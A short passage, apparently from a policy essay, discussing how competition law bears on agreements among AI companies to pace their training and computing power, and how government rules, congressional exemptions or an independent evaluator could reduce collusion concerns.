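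The legal risk is therefore an obstacle to a private agreement, but not to a common rule set by government. Companies can lawfully lobby together for such a rule, and Congress could exempt a pacing agreement from competition law. Without an exemption, if rivals checked on each other by directly exchanging plans for training and computing power, the exchange itself could look like collusion. Competition authorities would have less to object to if an independent evaluator published only whether each company had kept to its own declared pace.
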